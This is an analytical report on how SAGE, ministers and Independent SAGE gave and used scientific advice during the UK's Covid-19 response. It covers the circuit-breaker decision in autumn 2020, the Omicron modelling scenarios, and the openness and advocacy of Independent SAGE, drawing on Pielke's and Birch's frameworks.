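
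Hallett writes that the slogan "might have contributed" to this abuse, and the evidence does not support anything stronger. Scientists who appeared on television every day during a lockdown would have attracted some abuse whatever ministers said. Critics also accused modellers of relentless pessimism, which is an attack on their findings rather than on decisions wrongly credited to them. Still, it is reasonable to think that a government that keeps presenting its choices as the scientists' conclusions will direct some of the resulting anger at the scientists.

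The abuse could make it harder to recruit advisers next time. Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health who served unpaid on the Scottish government's advisory group and received death threats, said she did not know whether she would do it again. Hallett recommends standard terms of appointment for everyone on such groups. These terms would include support services, advice on personal security, pay for people whose advisory work takes them away from their jobs, and a clear statement of each adviser's role and the limits of their responsibility.

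## SAGE and the choice of options in autumn 2020 and December 2021

Infections in the UK were rising again by September 2020, and SAGE gave ministers a list of measures to consider. If the committee ever acted as an honest broker, it was probably then. Its members knew far more than they had in March. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Vallance wrote that he was much more confident that the scientists understood what the virus was doing, partly because a national survey now tracked infections in the community.

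On 17 September 2020, SAGE discussed a "circuit-breaker", a planned lockdown of two or three weeks. Four days later it agreed a shortlist of five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately, according to the *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020). The supporting paper, *Summary of the effectiveness and harms of different non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), gives a proposed duration for each.

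| Measure on the shortlist | Proposed duration |
|---|---|
| A circuit-breaker, with rules like those of late May | Two or three weeks |
| Advice to work from home for everyone who can | Indefinitely |
| A ban on meeting other households at home, except in a support bubble | Until infections fall |
| Closing bars, restaurants, cafes, indoor gyms and hairdressers | Until infections fall |
| Online teaching at universities and colleges, unless meeting in person is essential | The first term, until infections fall |

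These measures were more parts of one plan than rival options. SAGE estimated that the spring lockdown had cut the reproduction number, R, from 2.5–3 to 0.5–0.7. Since that lockdown combined many measures, each one alone had probably done little. SAGE was therefore highly confident that no single measure would bring R below 1. The circuit-breaker would reduce infections, and the other measures would stop them from rising again quickly.

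A circuit-breaker delays the growth of an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people catch the virus each day and that the number doubles every fortnight. Without a break, daily infections reach 20,000 after two weeks. If a two-week break makes them halve instead, they fall to 5,000 and take another four weeks to reach 20,000 once the old rules return, a delay of four weeks overall. SAGE also expected a delay of about four weeks. It warned on 24 September that one break was "not a long-term solution" and that the country would need either more breaks or lasting measures.

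SAGE wanted ministers to act. It wrote that a package of measures "will need to be adopted", and in the supporting paper it predicted "catastrophic consequences" if they did nothing. It was less firm about the circuit-breaker, which it listed first but did not rank above the other measures. It also admitted that the evidence on individual measures was weak. Some advisers pressed harder in private. *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?*, a study based on 93 interviews with ten scientific advisers, quotes one who was "writing one-page summaries" to persuade ministers that the country was back where it had been in late February. The ten advisers had rarely wanted to recommend one policy over another.

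The shortlist went beyond arbitration, since SAGE chose which measures to put forward and described their harms, including the heavier burden on poor people. But a broker would have offered more variety. Ministers could choose how many measures to adopt, but every measure served the same strategy of driving infections down. SAGE left contact tracing and infection control in care homes outside the paper's scope, and the shortlist included no option for concentrating protection on the old and the sick. In SAGE's defence, the government's own aim was to keep R below 1, and the list showed how to do that. The list was a good answer to a question about means, though SAGE also strongly urged ministers to act on it promptly.

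### What ministers chose instead

Ministers at first adopted only one of the five measures, the advice to work from home, and preferred milder rules of their own. On 14 September they had limited social gatherings to six people, and on 24 September they ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10pm. SAGE had given no specific advice on the "rule of six". Vallance and Whitty told ministers that the curfew would probably not halt the epidemic, and by mid-October a survey had found no significant effect of the curfew on how many people participants met.

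On 12 October Johnson announced three tiers of local restrictions, again without consulting SAGE. Vallance and Whitty had seen the plan, and their 9 October email to the Cabinet Secretary is the closest thing to honest brokering in the autumn records. They described two options that might achieve the prime minister's goals. One was to hold R at or below 1 wherever the virus was spreading fast, which would probably take five or six months of restrictions. The other was a break of two to four weeks with very strong measures. They thought the top tier's minimum rules were too weak for a short break and would not last long enough for sustained control. Vallance recognised that the decision was difficult and wanted ministers to understand "the implications of the choice made".

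The email brokered options for meeting a goal that ministers had already set. It was the work of two officials, and SAGE had no part in it. It didn't change the policy. On 31 October, when England had an estimated 50,000 to 63,000 new infections a day, Johnson announced a second national lockdown, which ran from 5 November to 2 December.

In a statement on the report, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Hallett criticised another "failure to take timely and effective action". She concluded that a circuit-breaker in late September or early October could have made the second lockdown shorter and less severe. The Inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), adds that it "might conceivably" have avoided the lockdown altogether. But Vallance told the Inquiry that a single circuit-breaker would not have prevented a second lockdown, at least on its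 own, though it might have let the government plan later restrictions better. His doubt also bears on the economic case for a circuit-breaker, which depends heavily on what it would have prevented later.

### The meeting of 20 September

Johnson had also heard from scientists who disagreed with SAGE. Over the summer he had grown sceptical of new restrictions and interested in Sweden's approach and the ideas of the Oxford professors Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan. Vallance, Whitty and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, thought he should question these scientists directly. They arranged a meeting for the evening of Sunday 20 September and invited Gupta, Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Edmunds and McLean also spoke. All five received the same question: "Should government intervene now and if so, how?"

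The briefing papers appear in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023). Gupta started from a value judgement. She wrote that society accepts a certain number of flu deaths without changing its way of life, so extraordinary measures were justified only if Covid carried a higher risk of death. If it did, she saw two solutions. The government could restrict everyone until a vaccine arrived, at "a huge social and economic cost", or it could protect the vulnerable while people at low risk built up immunity. She preferred the second.

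Tegnell gave the sceptics less support than they might have hoped. He answered yes to the question, and called it a "myth" that Sweden had done nothing. He recommended combining legal and voluntary measures that a country could sustain for a long time, and admitted that the evidence for most of them was limited. McLean warned that the epidemic would exceed the government's planning assumptions within days. Edmunds wanted a large package of measures quickly, and an even wider one if schools were to stay open.

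Vallance recalled that none of the speakers opposed taking some further action, and that Johnson found the dissenters' ideas impractical. Vallance's account needs some care because he was on one side of the argument. He wrote that Gupta and Heneghan both thought Covid no worse than flu and wanted the whole population to catch it. Gupta's paper is more guarded. She proposed testing for both viruses to compare the risks, and objected to the use of "herd immunity" to mean letting Covid spread indiscriminately.

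The meeting had open advocates on several sides, which came close to Pielke's substitute for an honest broker. It widened the argument more than SAGE's shortlist did the next day, but the guests included no economist and nobody to speak for schools. Vallance found that some presentations were more specific than others, so Johnson could not easily compare the proposals. Johnson may also have already been leaning towards a milder course. The government's Covid-19 Taskforce had met earlier that Sunday, and an email that evening recorded a request for a "lead option" paper containing relatively mild measures and a 10pm curfew.

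### No equivalent of SAGE for economics

Ministers had no comparable list of economic consequences. SAGE told them to consider the economic analysis alongside its own, and said this work was under way "under the auspices of the Chief Economist". But Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury never modelled the economic effect of a circuit-breaker.

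Treasury officials wrote a briefing for the chancellor before a ministerial meeting in September. According to Hallett, they called a circuit-breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic effect of going without one. So officials and scientists had both called the course they opposed "catastrophic", but neither the briefing nor the scientists' paper compared the harms of the two courses.

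The comparison matters because a circuit-breaker might avoid a longer closure later. Let *C* be the cost of the circuit-breaker and *L* the cost of a later lockdown. Let *q* be the probability of that lockdown without a circuit-breaker, and *r* the probability with one. Leaving aside every other effect, the circuit-breaker saves money if

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a circuit-breaker costs £10 billion and a later lockdown £25 billion. If the circuit-breaker cuts the chance of a lockdown from 90% to 40%, it saves £12.5 billion on average, more than it costs. If it cuts the chance only to 70%, it saves £5 billion, less than it costs. Economists would have to estimate the costs and epidemiologists the probabilities, so neither a Treasury paper that covers only costs nor a SAGE paper that covers only infections can settle whether to impose one.

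Lombardelli argued that nobody could produce reliable figures, because nobody knew how the virus or the restrictions would change people's behaviour. The difficulty was real, but SAGE's modellers faced much the same one and reported ranges. Hallett also heard evidence that a model combining economics and epidemiology was possible. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury could do the work itself. Hallett judged their confidence in the Treasury "misplaced".

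SAGE could also have included economists, as its Welsh equivalent did, but in England the government did not want this. A senior adviser told MPs that SAGE had been "very clearly instructed" to leave economic effects to the Treasury. *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?* distinguishes assembling evidence about jobs and incomes, which a committee of experts can do, from deciding how much economic losses should count against illness and death, which is for ministers. The government could have let SAGE assemble the evidence and still left that decision to ministers.

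An incomplete list can also distort the choice without anyone intending it. Ministers had estimates of infections, which were published, and warnings about the economy, which were confidential and mostly general. A cautious minister might give the infection estimates more weight because they were numerical, while a minister hostile to restrictions could assume any economic cost they liked.

### Neutral advice and independent advice

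Birch separates two qualities that people often want in scientific advice. Advice is politically neutral if it avoids contested value judgements, such as how much money society should spend to save a life. It is politically independent if politicians have not constrained or influenced it. He thinks advice is never fully neutral or independent, and doesn't want it to be, because ministers should be able to ask questions and say which policies they are willing to consider. His example of a lapse from neutrality is SAGE's remark in February 2020 that stopping imported infections would take "draconian" measures, a word that implies closing the borders would go too far.

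His main worry about autumn 2020 is independence. In May, officials and modellers drew up a new reasonable worst case to guide planning for the autumn and winter. It assumed that infections would double in August and again in early September, and that people would then reduce their contacts enough to bring R down to about 1, keeping infections steady until the end of October. The official worst case therefore relied on the government acting promptly and successfully in September, which it did not do.

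Birch found a statement by the modellers, dated 16 September, that this scenario had been "agreed with ministers". Vallance later told MPs that the modellers worked from what the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit, saw as a reasonable worst case. Birch infers that the Cabinet Office asked for the optimistic assumptions, though he concedes that the documents don't show which ministers took part or what they said. He thinks politicians should be able to tell modellers which measures they are prepared to use, but not to insist that some unspecified measure will bring R to 1, because that is a claim about the epidemic.

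Another problem, according to one of the ten interviewed advisers, was that the rules required a worst-case scenario to be neutral about future policy, even though policy determined how the epidemic would go. In practice, the adviser said, infections rose to the level of the worst case "and then the government reacts". The scenario, which was meant for hospital planning, had therefore become a rough forecast of when ministers would change their minds.

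Birch's distinction helps to explain why the autumn advice is hard to classify. The worst case looked like neutral arithmetic but depended on an assumption that ministers had agreed to. The shortlist of 21 September was much more independent, since it contained advice that the prime minister did not want. But it was less neutral, because SAGE had selected measures by weighing their effect on the epidemic against health and social harms, and no epidemiological finding determines how to weigh these.

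### Consensus and minority views

SAGE reported its conclusions as a single agreed view. The practice followed Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty said the aim was to give a central view and indicate how widely opinion varied around it. Minority opinions usually didn't appear in the minutes.

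Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that this gave ministers "an overly limited set of options" and would "channel policy decisions along a particular route". Van-Tam defended the practice. He thought a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would inevitably ask Vallance and Whitty which one to believe, and would end up following one person's opinion instead of a view many experts had tested.

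Van-Tam and Woolhouse have partly different concerns. Van-Tam is worried about rival accounts of the facts, which a non-scientist can't easily judge, while Woolhouse is worried about a shortage of options. Scientists can agree on how fast infections are growing and still describe several responses. They can also disagree about the facts while all favouring the same response, as Tegnell and Edmunds partly did on 20 September.

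Autumn 2020 doesn't fit either prediction very well. SAGE's agreed advice did not lead Johnson to choose a circuit-breaker, and hearing rival scientists did not make him hand the decision to one of them. He chose measures that none of the scientists had put forward as sufficient. This is only one case, and Johnson was under pressure from the Treasury and his own MPs. Still, it suggests that ministers who dislike the options on offer may invent their own, which nobody will have assessed in advance. A longer list of options from SAGE, including an assessment of milder packages, would at least have shown Johnson the likely effects of such measures.

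Whitty admitted that leaving out minority views was a "potential weakness", but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion to the prime minister in person and that officials could watch SAGE's debates. This helped the prime minister and those officials, but ministers who read only the minutes, and the public who read them weeks later, might well have thought the scientists were unanimous.

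Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam. She found that the consensus approach worked and was worth the delay it caused, which Graham Medley, the co-chair of SPI-M-O, put at no more than two days. She wants future minutes to state the group's confidence in each view and explain the causes of any uncertainty. She also suggests that the advisory body provide "a menu of options" with advice on each, while ministers keep the decision. That would make the committee a broker as well as an arbiter, and it addresses Woolhouse's complaint about options better than his complaint about silent minorities.

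The menu is not among Hallett's 19 formal recommendations, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) deals only with those. The government passed her other findings to its policy teams "for consideration". It agreed that decision-makers need "a range of options to consider", and promised to develop a "suite of policy options" for community measures in a future pandemic, including ways to reduce unequal effects, but did not say that SAGE would write the options.

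The government was also cautious about publishing advice. Hallett had recommended that it routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The Cabinet Office repeated an existing promise to publish SAGE's papers when appropriate, but made no specific commitment on economic advice and left the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure. The government plans a central taskforce to coordinate analysis across government, which might bring the health and economic evidence together, but its plans do not include an economic counterpart to SAGE.

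### The Omicron scenarios

A scenario shows what would happen if certain conditions held, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. On 21 September 2020 Vallance and Whitty gave a press conference without ministers, at the request of the prime minister's communications team. Vallance showed a graph in which cases kept doubling every week and reached about 50,000 a day by mid-October. He said it was "not a prediction", but critics attacked it as one. He and Whitty took no questions because they expected to be asked about policy. Yet he understood that their job was to prepare the public for new measures, which is awkward for advisers who leave policy to others.

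The argument returned with the Omicron variant in December 2021. By then SAGE was more careful to separate its findings from the government's goals. On 7 December it told ministers to consider urgent measures "if the aim is to reduce" the risk of unsustainable pressure on the NHS (*Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 07 December 2021*, 2021). By 16 December infections in England were doubling about every two days.

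Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had just published a set of Omicron scenarios. The bank JP Morgan noticed that all the scenarios, even the optimistic ones, assumed the variant was as dangerous as its predecessor, Delta, although early evidence from South Africa suggested it was milder. Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked Medley about this on Twitter and described the exchange there in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* (2021).

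Medley replied that "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made", according to City AM's *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*. He also said that "we generally model what we are asked to model". In *What Patrick Vallance doesn’t say about Sage*, Nelson contrasted this remark with Vallance's account of a committee offering a breadth of advice. John Redwood, a Conservative MP, complained that leaving out better outcomes distorted the weighing of risks. Sam Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* for the Institute for Government, thought that journalists who saw a plot to frighten ministers had misunderstood, but that Medley's wording had invited the confusion.

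Medley's reasoning makes sense for some purposes. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know how bad things could get, and a mild scenario adds little. But a minister deciding whether to impose restrictions also has to consider imposing no further ones. The mild scenario is the main evidence for that option, so leaving it out makes the option look reckless. Even with a complete set of scenarios, the minister would also need some judgement of how likely each was.

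Medley and other members of the modelling group, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the worst case was only one of many futures that separate research teams were considering. JP Morgan's point concerned one university's study, so it doesn't show that nobody examined a milder variant. The modellers also argued that policymakers would rather have uncertain results now than precise ones too late to act on. This is a fair reason for publishing before anyone knew how severe Omicron was, but a weaker one for keeping severity fixed in every scenario, since a range of scenarios can show uncertainty about severity.

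Nelson wanted to know who had asked for these models, and Hallett gives part of the answer. From May 2020 the Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office was responsible for commissioning SAGE's advice. Its leader attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings from December 2020, which helped the scientists understand what policies were conceivable. But the modellers also started much of their research themselves, so Medley's explanation cannot account for everything they left out.

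Where he was right, the problem lies in the question the modellers were commissioned to answer. Suppose ministers ask, "How many people could die if we add no restrictions?" The modellers can answer honestly with a range of alarming figures. If ministers instead ask, "How likely are hospitals to run out of beds, and what would we lose by waiting a week for better data on severity?", the same modellers have to examine waiting as an option. In March 2020 the modellers neglected lockdown because they thought ministers wouldn't accept it. In December 2021 a narrow question could likewise lead unbiased modellers to leave out the case against new restrictions.

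The cabinet decided against another lockdown in December 2021. A year later, Nelson reported in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* that Medley had told him the modellers "made sure that the people we were talking to did understand". That would have helped the people they briefed, but not those who saw only the published figures.

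## Independent SAGE: open advice and open advocacy

In spring 2020 the government had published some of the papers SAGE discussed, but not its minutes or the names of the people who attended. Sir David King, who had been chief scientific adviser under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, objected to this and brought together a dozen scientists to give advice in public. They called themselves Independent SAGE, chose their own questions and told ministers what they should do.

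### Secrecy and a rival committee

Vallance (2020) defended the secrecy in a letter to MPs dated 4 April, *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups*. Government security advisers had recommended withholding participants' names, partly for the scientists' safety and partly to protect them from lobbying and "other forms of unwanted influence". Participants were free to say that they had attended. The government would publish the minutes and names once SAGE stopped meeting about the emergency.

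The arrangement had kept out lobbyists, but the defence that it shielded scientists from influence became harder to accept on 24 April, when the Guardian revealed that two of the prime minister's political advisers, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, had attended SAGE. According to a blog post that July by CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, Downing Street said the two had not taken part in the discussions. *Bespoke science* (2025), a study of pandemic advisory committees, reports that staff from the prime minister's office attended regularly from 20 February.

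King told Science in May 2020 that the public could not judge whether ministers were following advice that nobody outside government could read. He drew on the inquiry into the government's handling of mad cow disease, which had reported around the time of his appointment in 2000. The inquiry concluded that ministers had told scientists what to say, and that advisers should be able to publish what they told government. From the beginning, the group aimed to change government policy as well as to open up scientific advice. King said the project came from "a dissatisfaction with the way the government has responded to this crisis".

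The Citizens, a campaigning organisation that the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had founded the year before, helped set up Independent SAGE. The group first met on 4 May, live on YouTube. On the same day, the government named all but two of the participants in SAGE.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2020 | Vallance tells MPs that some papers are online, and that names and minutes will follow after the emergency |
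| 23 April 2020 | Vallance and Whitty promise larger batches of papers, roughly once a month |
| 4 May 2020 | The government publishes most of the names; Independent SAGE meets for the first time |
| 19 May 2020 | MPs complain that 92 of 120 papers are still unpublished |
| 29 May 2020 | The government publishes SAGE's past minutes |
| 30 April 2021 | The number of published papers and minutes reaches 684 |

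King did not think the timing on 4 May was a coincidence. His colleagues were more cautious. *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, Laurie Clarke's October 2021 feature for the BMJ, reports that Deenan Pillay, a virologist who chaired Independent SAGE after King, would not claim that the group had influenced the date.

The documents support Pillay's caution. MPs had been pressing Vallance about SAGE's membership since Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, sent a letter on 30 March 2020. Vallance and Whitty (2020) had promised the monthly batches of papers eleven days before Independent SAGE first met. On 24 April, Whitty told the committee that there was "no reason in principle" to withhold the evidence, provided ministers saw it first (Research Professional News, *Chief medical officer defends openness of group as secrecy row snowballs*).

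Those promises covered SAGE's papers but not its minutes or membership. The government changed its mind about members' names between 23 April and 4 May, when the Guardian's story was fresh and newspapers were starting to report King's plans. It released the minutes ten days after the MPs' complaint, which Research Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee inquiry calls for a better distinction* describes. By then, Independent SAGE had been meeting in public for over three weeks. CRASSH concluded that nobody could identify a single cause but that the group had probably added to the pressure. That seems about right. The group may have brought the minutes' release forward, but MPs and journalists had started pushing without it.

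The government had never before released SAGE's minutes during an emergency, according to *COVID-19 and science advice on the 'Grand Stage'*, a study of the minutes. Within a year it had published 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. However, the director of the Government Office for Science told the Covid Inquiry that publication had led to more abuse of the scientists, as reported in openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*.

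### Briefings, reports and reach

The group's members came from public health, virology, mathematics and the behavioural sciences, and none took payment. They met online every Thursday evening. From 26 June 2020, just after the government ended its daily press conferences, they also held a public briefing every Friday. One of the group's two mathematicians, Christina Pagel or Kit Yates, presented the week's figures. A guest or member might then discuss a subject such as long Covid or vaccine safety, and journalists and the public asked questions in the second half.

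By October 2021, according to Clarke, the media had cited the group more than 85,000 times, and it had 160,000 followers on Twitter and 18,000 subscribers on YouTube. A typical briefing drew only 1,200 to 1,500 live viewers on YouTube and 300 on Twitter, and another 10,000 to 20,000 people watched later. Most people who heard from the group probably did so through newspapers and television, where its members appeared as individual experts and reporters chose which remarks to use.

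The psychologist Susan Michie took part in both SAGE and Independent SAGE, and six of the seven scientists on Independent SAGE's behavioural subgroup also sat on SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural group. Pagel said the two bodies' advice very rarely diverged.

SAGE stopped meeting on Covid in February 2022, but Independent SAGE continued giving briefings until 1 December 2023. Independent SAGE's *About* page lists 62 reports, 50 short statements and 139 briefings. According to the page, the group has not formally disbanded and would restart if circumstances changed. Its members still write a newsletter.

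### From schools to zero Covid

Schools were one of the group's first subjects. The government wanted English primary schools to start reopening on 1 June 2020. In late May, after consulting parents and teachers, Independent SAGE advised waiting. It estimated that a two-week delay might halve children's risk of infection, and thought it would also help the country build a working contact-tracing system. Some schools used the report to justify opening later.

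In June and October, Independent SAGE published plans for the contact-tracing system. The government had given much of the work to private companies running call centres. The group wanted local public health teams to lead the tracing instead, because they knew their areas and some already traced contacts for diseases such as tuberculosis. It also wanted the state to provide money, food and sometimes accommodation to people who had to isolate, since many could not afford to stay at home.

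The group's most ambitious proposal was zero Covid. In the summer of 2020 it urged the government to suppress the virus as far as possible and eventually eliminate it from the UK, as New Zealand had done. In its July report, the group called the prospect of many thousands more deaths "unacceptable", but acknowledged that smallpox was the only human disease ever eradicated.

An example with invented figures shows what the proposal involved. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus each day, each infects 0.8 others on average, and each round of infection takes five days. Daily infections then fall by a fifth every five days, reaching 100 after a little over seven weeks, 10 after another seven, and one after seven more. The first seven weeks cut daily infections by 900 and the last seven by only nine, so the last stretch is worthwhile only if the country can then lift its restrictions and keep the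 virus out. Experts can assess whether contact tracing and border controls would make that possible, but how many months of restrictions people should accept for that chance is a value judgement.

The members argued that countries which had suppressed the virus had also protected their economies, so they did not think they were asking the public to choose health over prosperity. They argued that the best policy would combine the most suppression with the fewest restrictions, for example by ventilating public buildings instead of closing them. The comparison with other countries gives this some support, but New Zealand had eliminated a small epidemic, whereas Britain had already had a very large one, so the same policy might have taken longer and cost more in Britain.

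Ministers in London never publicly considered the idea, though it had more influence in Scotland. In autumn 2020 the group called for early restrictions to prevent a second lockdown, but backed a circuit-breaker only after SAGE had. The group sometimes agreed with the government. When ministers lengthened the gap between vaccine doses in early 2021 so that more people could have a first dose quickly, many scientists objected, but Independent SAGE looked at the evidence and supported the decision.

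Independent SAGE's most criticised warning came in July 2021, when England was about to lift its remaining restrictions. Members signed a letter in the Lancet that called the plan "a dangerous and unethical experiment" and cited the health secretary's statement that cases could reach 100,000 a day. Cases peaked at about 45,000 a day, which critics treated as proof of alarmism. The group replied that people had been more careful than the rules required, and that infection and death rates were still far higher than in most neighbouring countries. The lower peak does not show that the group made a false forecast, because the 100,000 figure came from the health secretary, who had said only that cases could reach it. Case numbers also could not settle whether the plan was unethical.

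### Which role each output fits

Independent SAGE was sometimes an arbiter and sometimes an advocate, often within the same hour.

| Output | What the group did | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly review of cases and deaths | Explained published figures and answered questions | Science arbiter, serving the public |
| Criticism of subsidised restaurant meals | Argued that the subsidy worked against the government's own aim of reducing infections | Between arbiter and advocate |
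| Schools report, May 2020 | Estimated the effect of a delay and recommended one | Issue advocate |
| Plans for test and trace, 2020 | Recommended local control and help for people isolating | Issue advocate |
| Zero Covid, July 2020 | Recommended a national goal | Issue advocate |
| Statement on vaccine doses, 2021 | Endorsed the government's policy | Issue advocate |

Criticism of the government is the hardest of the group's outputs to classify as advice or advocacy. An adviser who points out that ministers rejected SAGE's proposed circuit-breaker lockdown is stating a fact that anyone can check in the minutes. Saying that subsidised meals spread the virus is also a factual claim. But an adviser who says the subsidy was wrong must also judge that the extra infections mattered more than the restaurants' income. The group could have avoided some of this difficulty by judging the government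 against its own announced aims, and on restaurants it partly did.

None of these outputs laid out several courses of action and left the choice to others. The title of the group's first report, published on 12 May 2020, was a question about the UK's options, but the subtitle presented the report as recommendations. In an account of their first year, the members wrote that they wanted policy to reduce infections while protecting the least advantaged from both the virus and the restrictions, and that this made them issue advocates in Pielke's sense.

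### Open advocacy under a borrowed name

Under Pielke's 2007 definition, advocacy is stealthy if the advocate claims to be giving purely scientific advice. Most of Independent SAGE's recommendations were clearly not stealthy in this sense. Its zero Covid report openly argued for a policy. Pillay was also open about the politics, telling Clarke that the response to Covid had been very political "and science has had to become political".

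But King had introduced the group as a source of "robust, unbiased advice", and its website carried the words "Following the Science", a dig at ministers that also made the same claim they did. When the Daily Mail called the group left-wing, King replied that political ideology was irrelevant and that scientific experts gave scientific, not political, advice. The members did not state that they were issue advocates until 2022, after most of their campaigns.

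Independent SAGE's name caused confusion from the start. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, announced on Twitter that SAGE had found 1 June too soon to open schools. She meant Independent SAGE, and later deleted the post. Broadcasters made the same mistake with members they interviewed. Ian Boyd, who sat on SAGE, told Clarke that the name had "almost certainly created confusion", and Vallance has said that he warned the group it would. James Wilsdon, who studies research policy at Sheffield, admired the group's communication but thought the name made it seem more authoritative than it was. A viewer who mistook the group for the official committee would have taken an advocate's recommendation for an arbiter's advice. The group had not lied, but it had chosen a name that made this mistake likely, and kept it after people began to make the mistake.

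"Independent" was accurate in that the group took no instructions from ministers. In Birch's terms, it had political independence without political neutrality, and a listener could easily confuse the two. Its link with The Citizens further complicates its claim to independence. The organisation ran the group's social media, handled press enquiries and raised more than £40,000 for it from about 1,600 donors. Independent SAGE and The Citizens both say that the campaigners had no influence over the scientific content, and Clarke found no evidence that they did. But Cadwalladr wrote in May 2021 that The Citizens had been running several projects "in stealth mode", and Independent SAGE was one of them. François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London and a critic of the group, objected that it had presented itself as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics, not that it had political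 founders as such.

Readers had even less chance of discovering that members disagreed. In the summer of 2020, Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health at Newcastle, thought the evidence did not yet justify requiring masks by law, and she doubted the case for mass testing. She declined to endorse the group's reports on these subjects and asked to add a note explaining why, as dissenters can in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Her colleagues refused. In an email that Clarke saw, Pillay described the group as "generally similar-minded experts wanting to rapidly impact on UK govt policy", and argued that publishing minority views "will significantly reduce our impact". The group did not renew Pollock's membership that September.

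This dispute was partly about how much evidence is enough. The members had agreed to make recommendations when they thought the evidence was sufficient, even if it was not conclusive, because they feared that calls for more certainty would delay action, as such calls had with tobacco and other harmful products. Pollock feared the harm done by measures that might not work. Readers of the mask report would have learned the group's answer, but not that Pollock, one of the group's professors of public health, weighed these two risks differently.

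Pillay's reasoning suits a campaign, since campaigners rarely publish the case against themselves, but it does not suit a body that had promised to show the public how scientists argue. King had streamed the first meeting so that people could see "discussions and disagreements and arguments", and another founder, Anthony Costello, had said that the group would bring different viewpoints together. SAGE also left minority views out of its minutes, but its aim was to give ministers advice that many experts had tested, whereas Pillay's email was about influence. The group came closest to stealth here because, although it was open about what it wanted, it made the scientific support look more united than it was.

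The members have since said that they should have begun more of their statements with the aim, such as "in order to keep schools open", before saying what they proposed. This would have helped viewers see where the findings stopped. They also considered working more closely with opposition parties and trade unions, but held back partly because doing so would have helped critics who called them political rather than scientific. Their hesitation suggests they never quite decided whether to be seen as advocates.

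### What a shadow advisory body adds

Pielke counts Independent SAGE among the "shadow" advisory bodies, groups of qualified experts who organise themselves to challenge official advice or government policy. He thinks they can help when they push a government to be more open or accountable. For example, an independent group of scientists gave useful advice in the Philippines. But he warns that some promote fringe views or political agendas "couched in the language of science", and that competing advisers may damage trust in expertise. Experiments, discussed later in this report, are a better test of that effect on trust than the history of one group.

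Sweden's Vetenskapsforum, or Science Forum, is Pielke's other example. Scientists and doctors founded it in June 2020, and it later had about 40 members. Its members wrote articles and gave interviews on subjects including masks, airborne transmission and the spread of infection among children. Sweden's official position on these questions differed from the international consensus, according to *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (Brusselaers et al., 2022). The forum was therefore disputing the official experts' factual claims, whereas Independent SAGE mostly accepted SAGE's findings and attacked what ministers did with them. The Swedish public had to decide which scientists to believe about how the virus spread, which is harder for a layperson than deciding whether ministers had been too slow.

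*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball and colleagues, 2022) gives the best reason for having Independent SAGE, even though it agreed with SAGE so often. The paper is partly a defence of its authors' own work, since two of the four, Michie and Robert West, belonged to Independent SAGE. They point out that official modellers estimated what would happen when England lifted its restrictions in July 2021 but not what would happen if it kept them, apparently because nobody had asked. The Omicron scenarios five months later had the opposite problem, giving too little attention to the option of adding no restrictions. An outside group can discuss an option that ministers have left out of their questions, and Independent SAGE did argue for keeping the restrictions in July. But it had no modelling team of its own, so it could not supply the missing estimates.

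Michie and colleagues also want official advisers to speak more freely. Vallance and Whitty said almost nothing in public when Cummings appeared to break the lockdown rules or when ministers refused to wear masks in Parliament, although this behaviour undermined the advice. They propose that chief advisers should face the press without ministers beside them, correct ministers who misstate the evidence, and say when a policy departs from the advice. An arbiter could do all of this without taking a view on what the policy should be.

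In *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research*, Greenhalgh, Costello, Cruickshank and colleagues (2025) draw broader lessons from their years in the group. Their principles include clear and open information, dialogue with the public, attention to inequality, and support for advocacy groups. The last principle shows again that they don't regard advocacy as a lapse. They call their public dialogue effective, but also propose research to build an evidence base for informal advisory groups, which suggests that much of that evidence is still missing.

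There is little evidence that Independent SAGE influenced policy. Clarke thought it "conceivable" that the group's publicity had helped bring about one of the world's strictest lockdowns in early 2021. Wilsdon, more cautiously, said one could argue that a strong voice for lockdown pulls the whole debate in that direction. But infections were also rising very fast that winter, and the group's members describe their effect on Westminster as at best indirect. Pagel said the politicians who took up their recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power".

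### The case for taking sides

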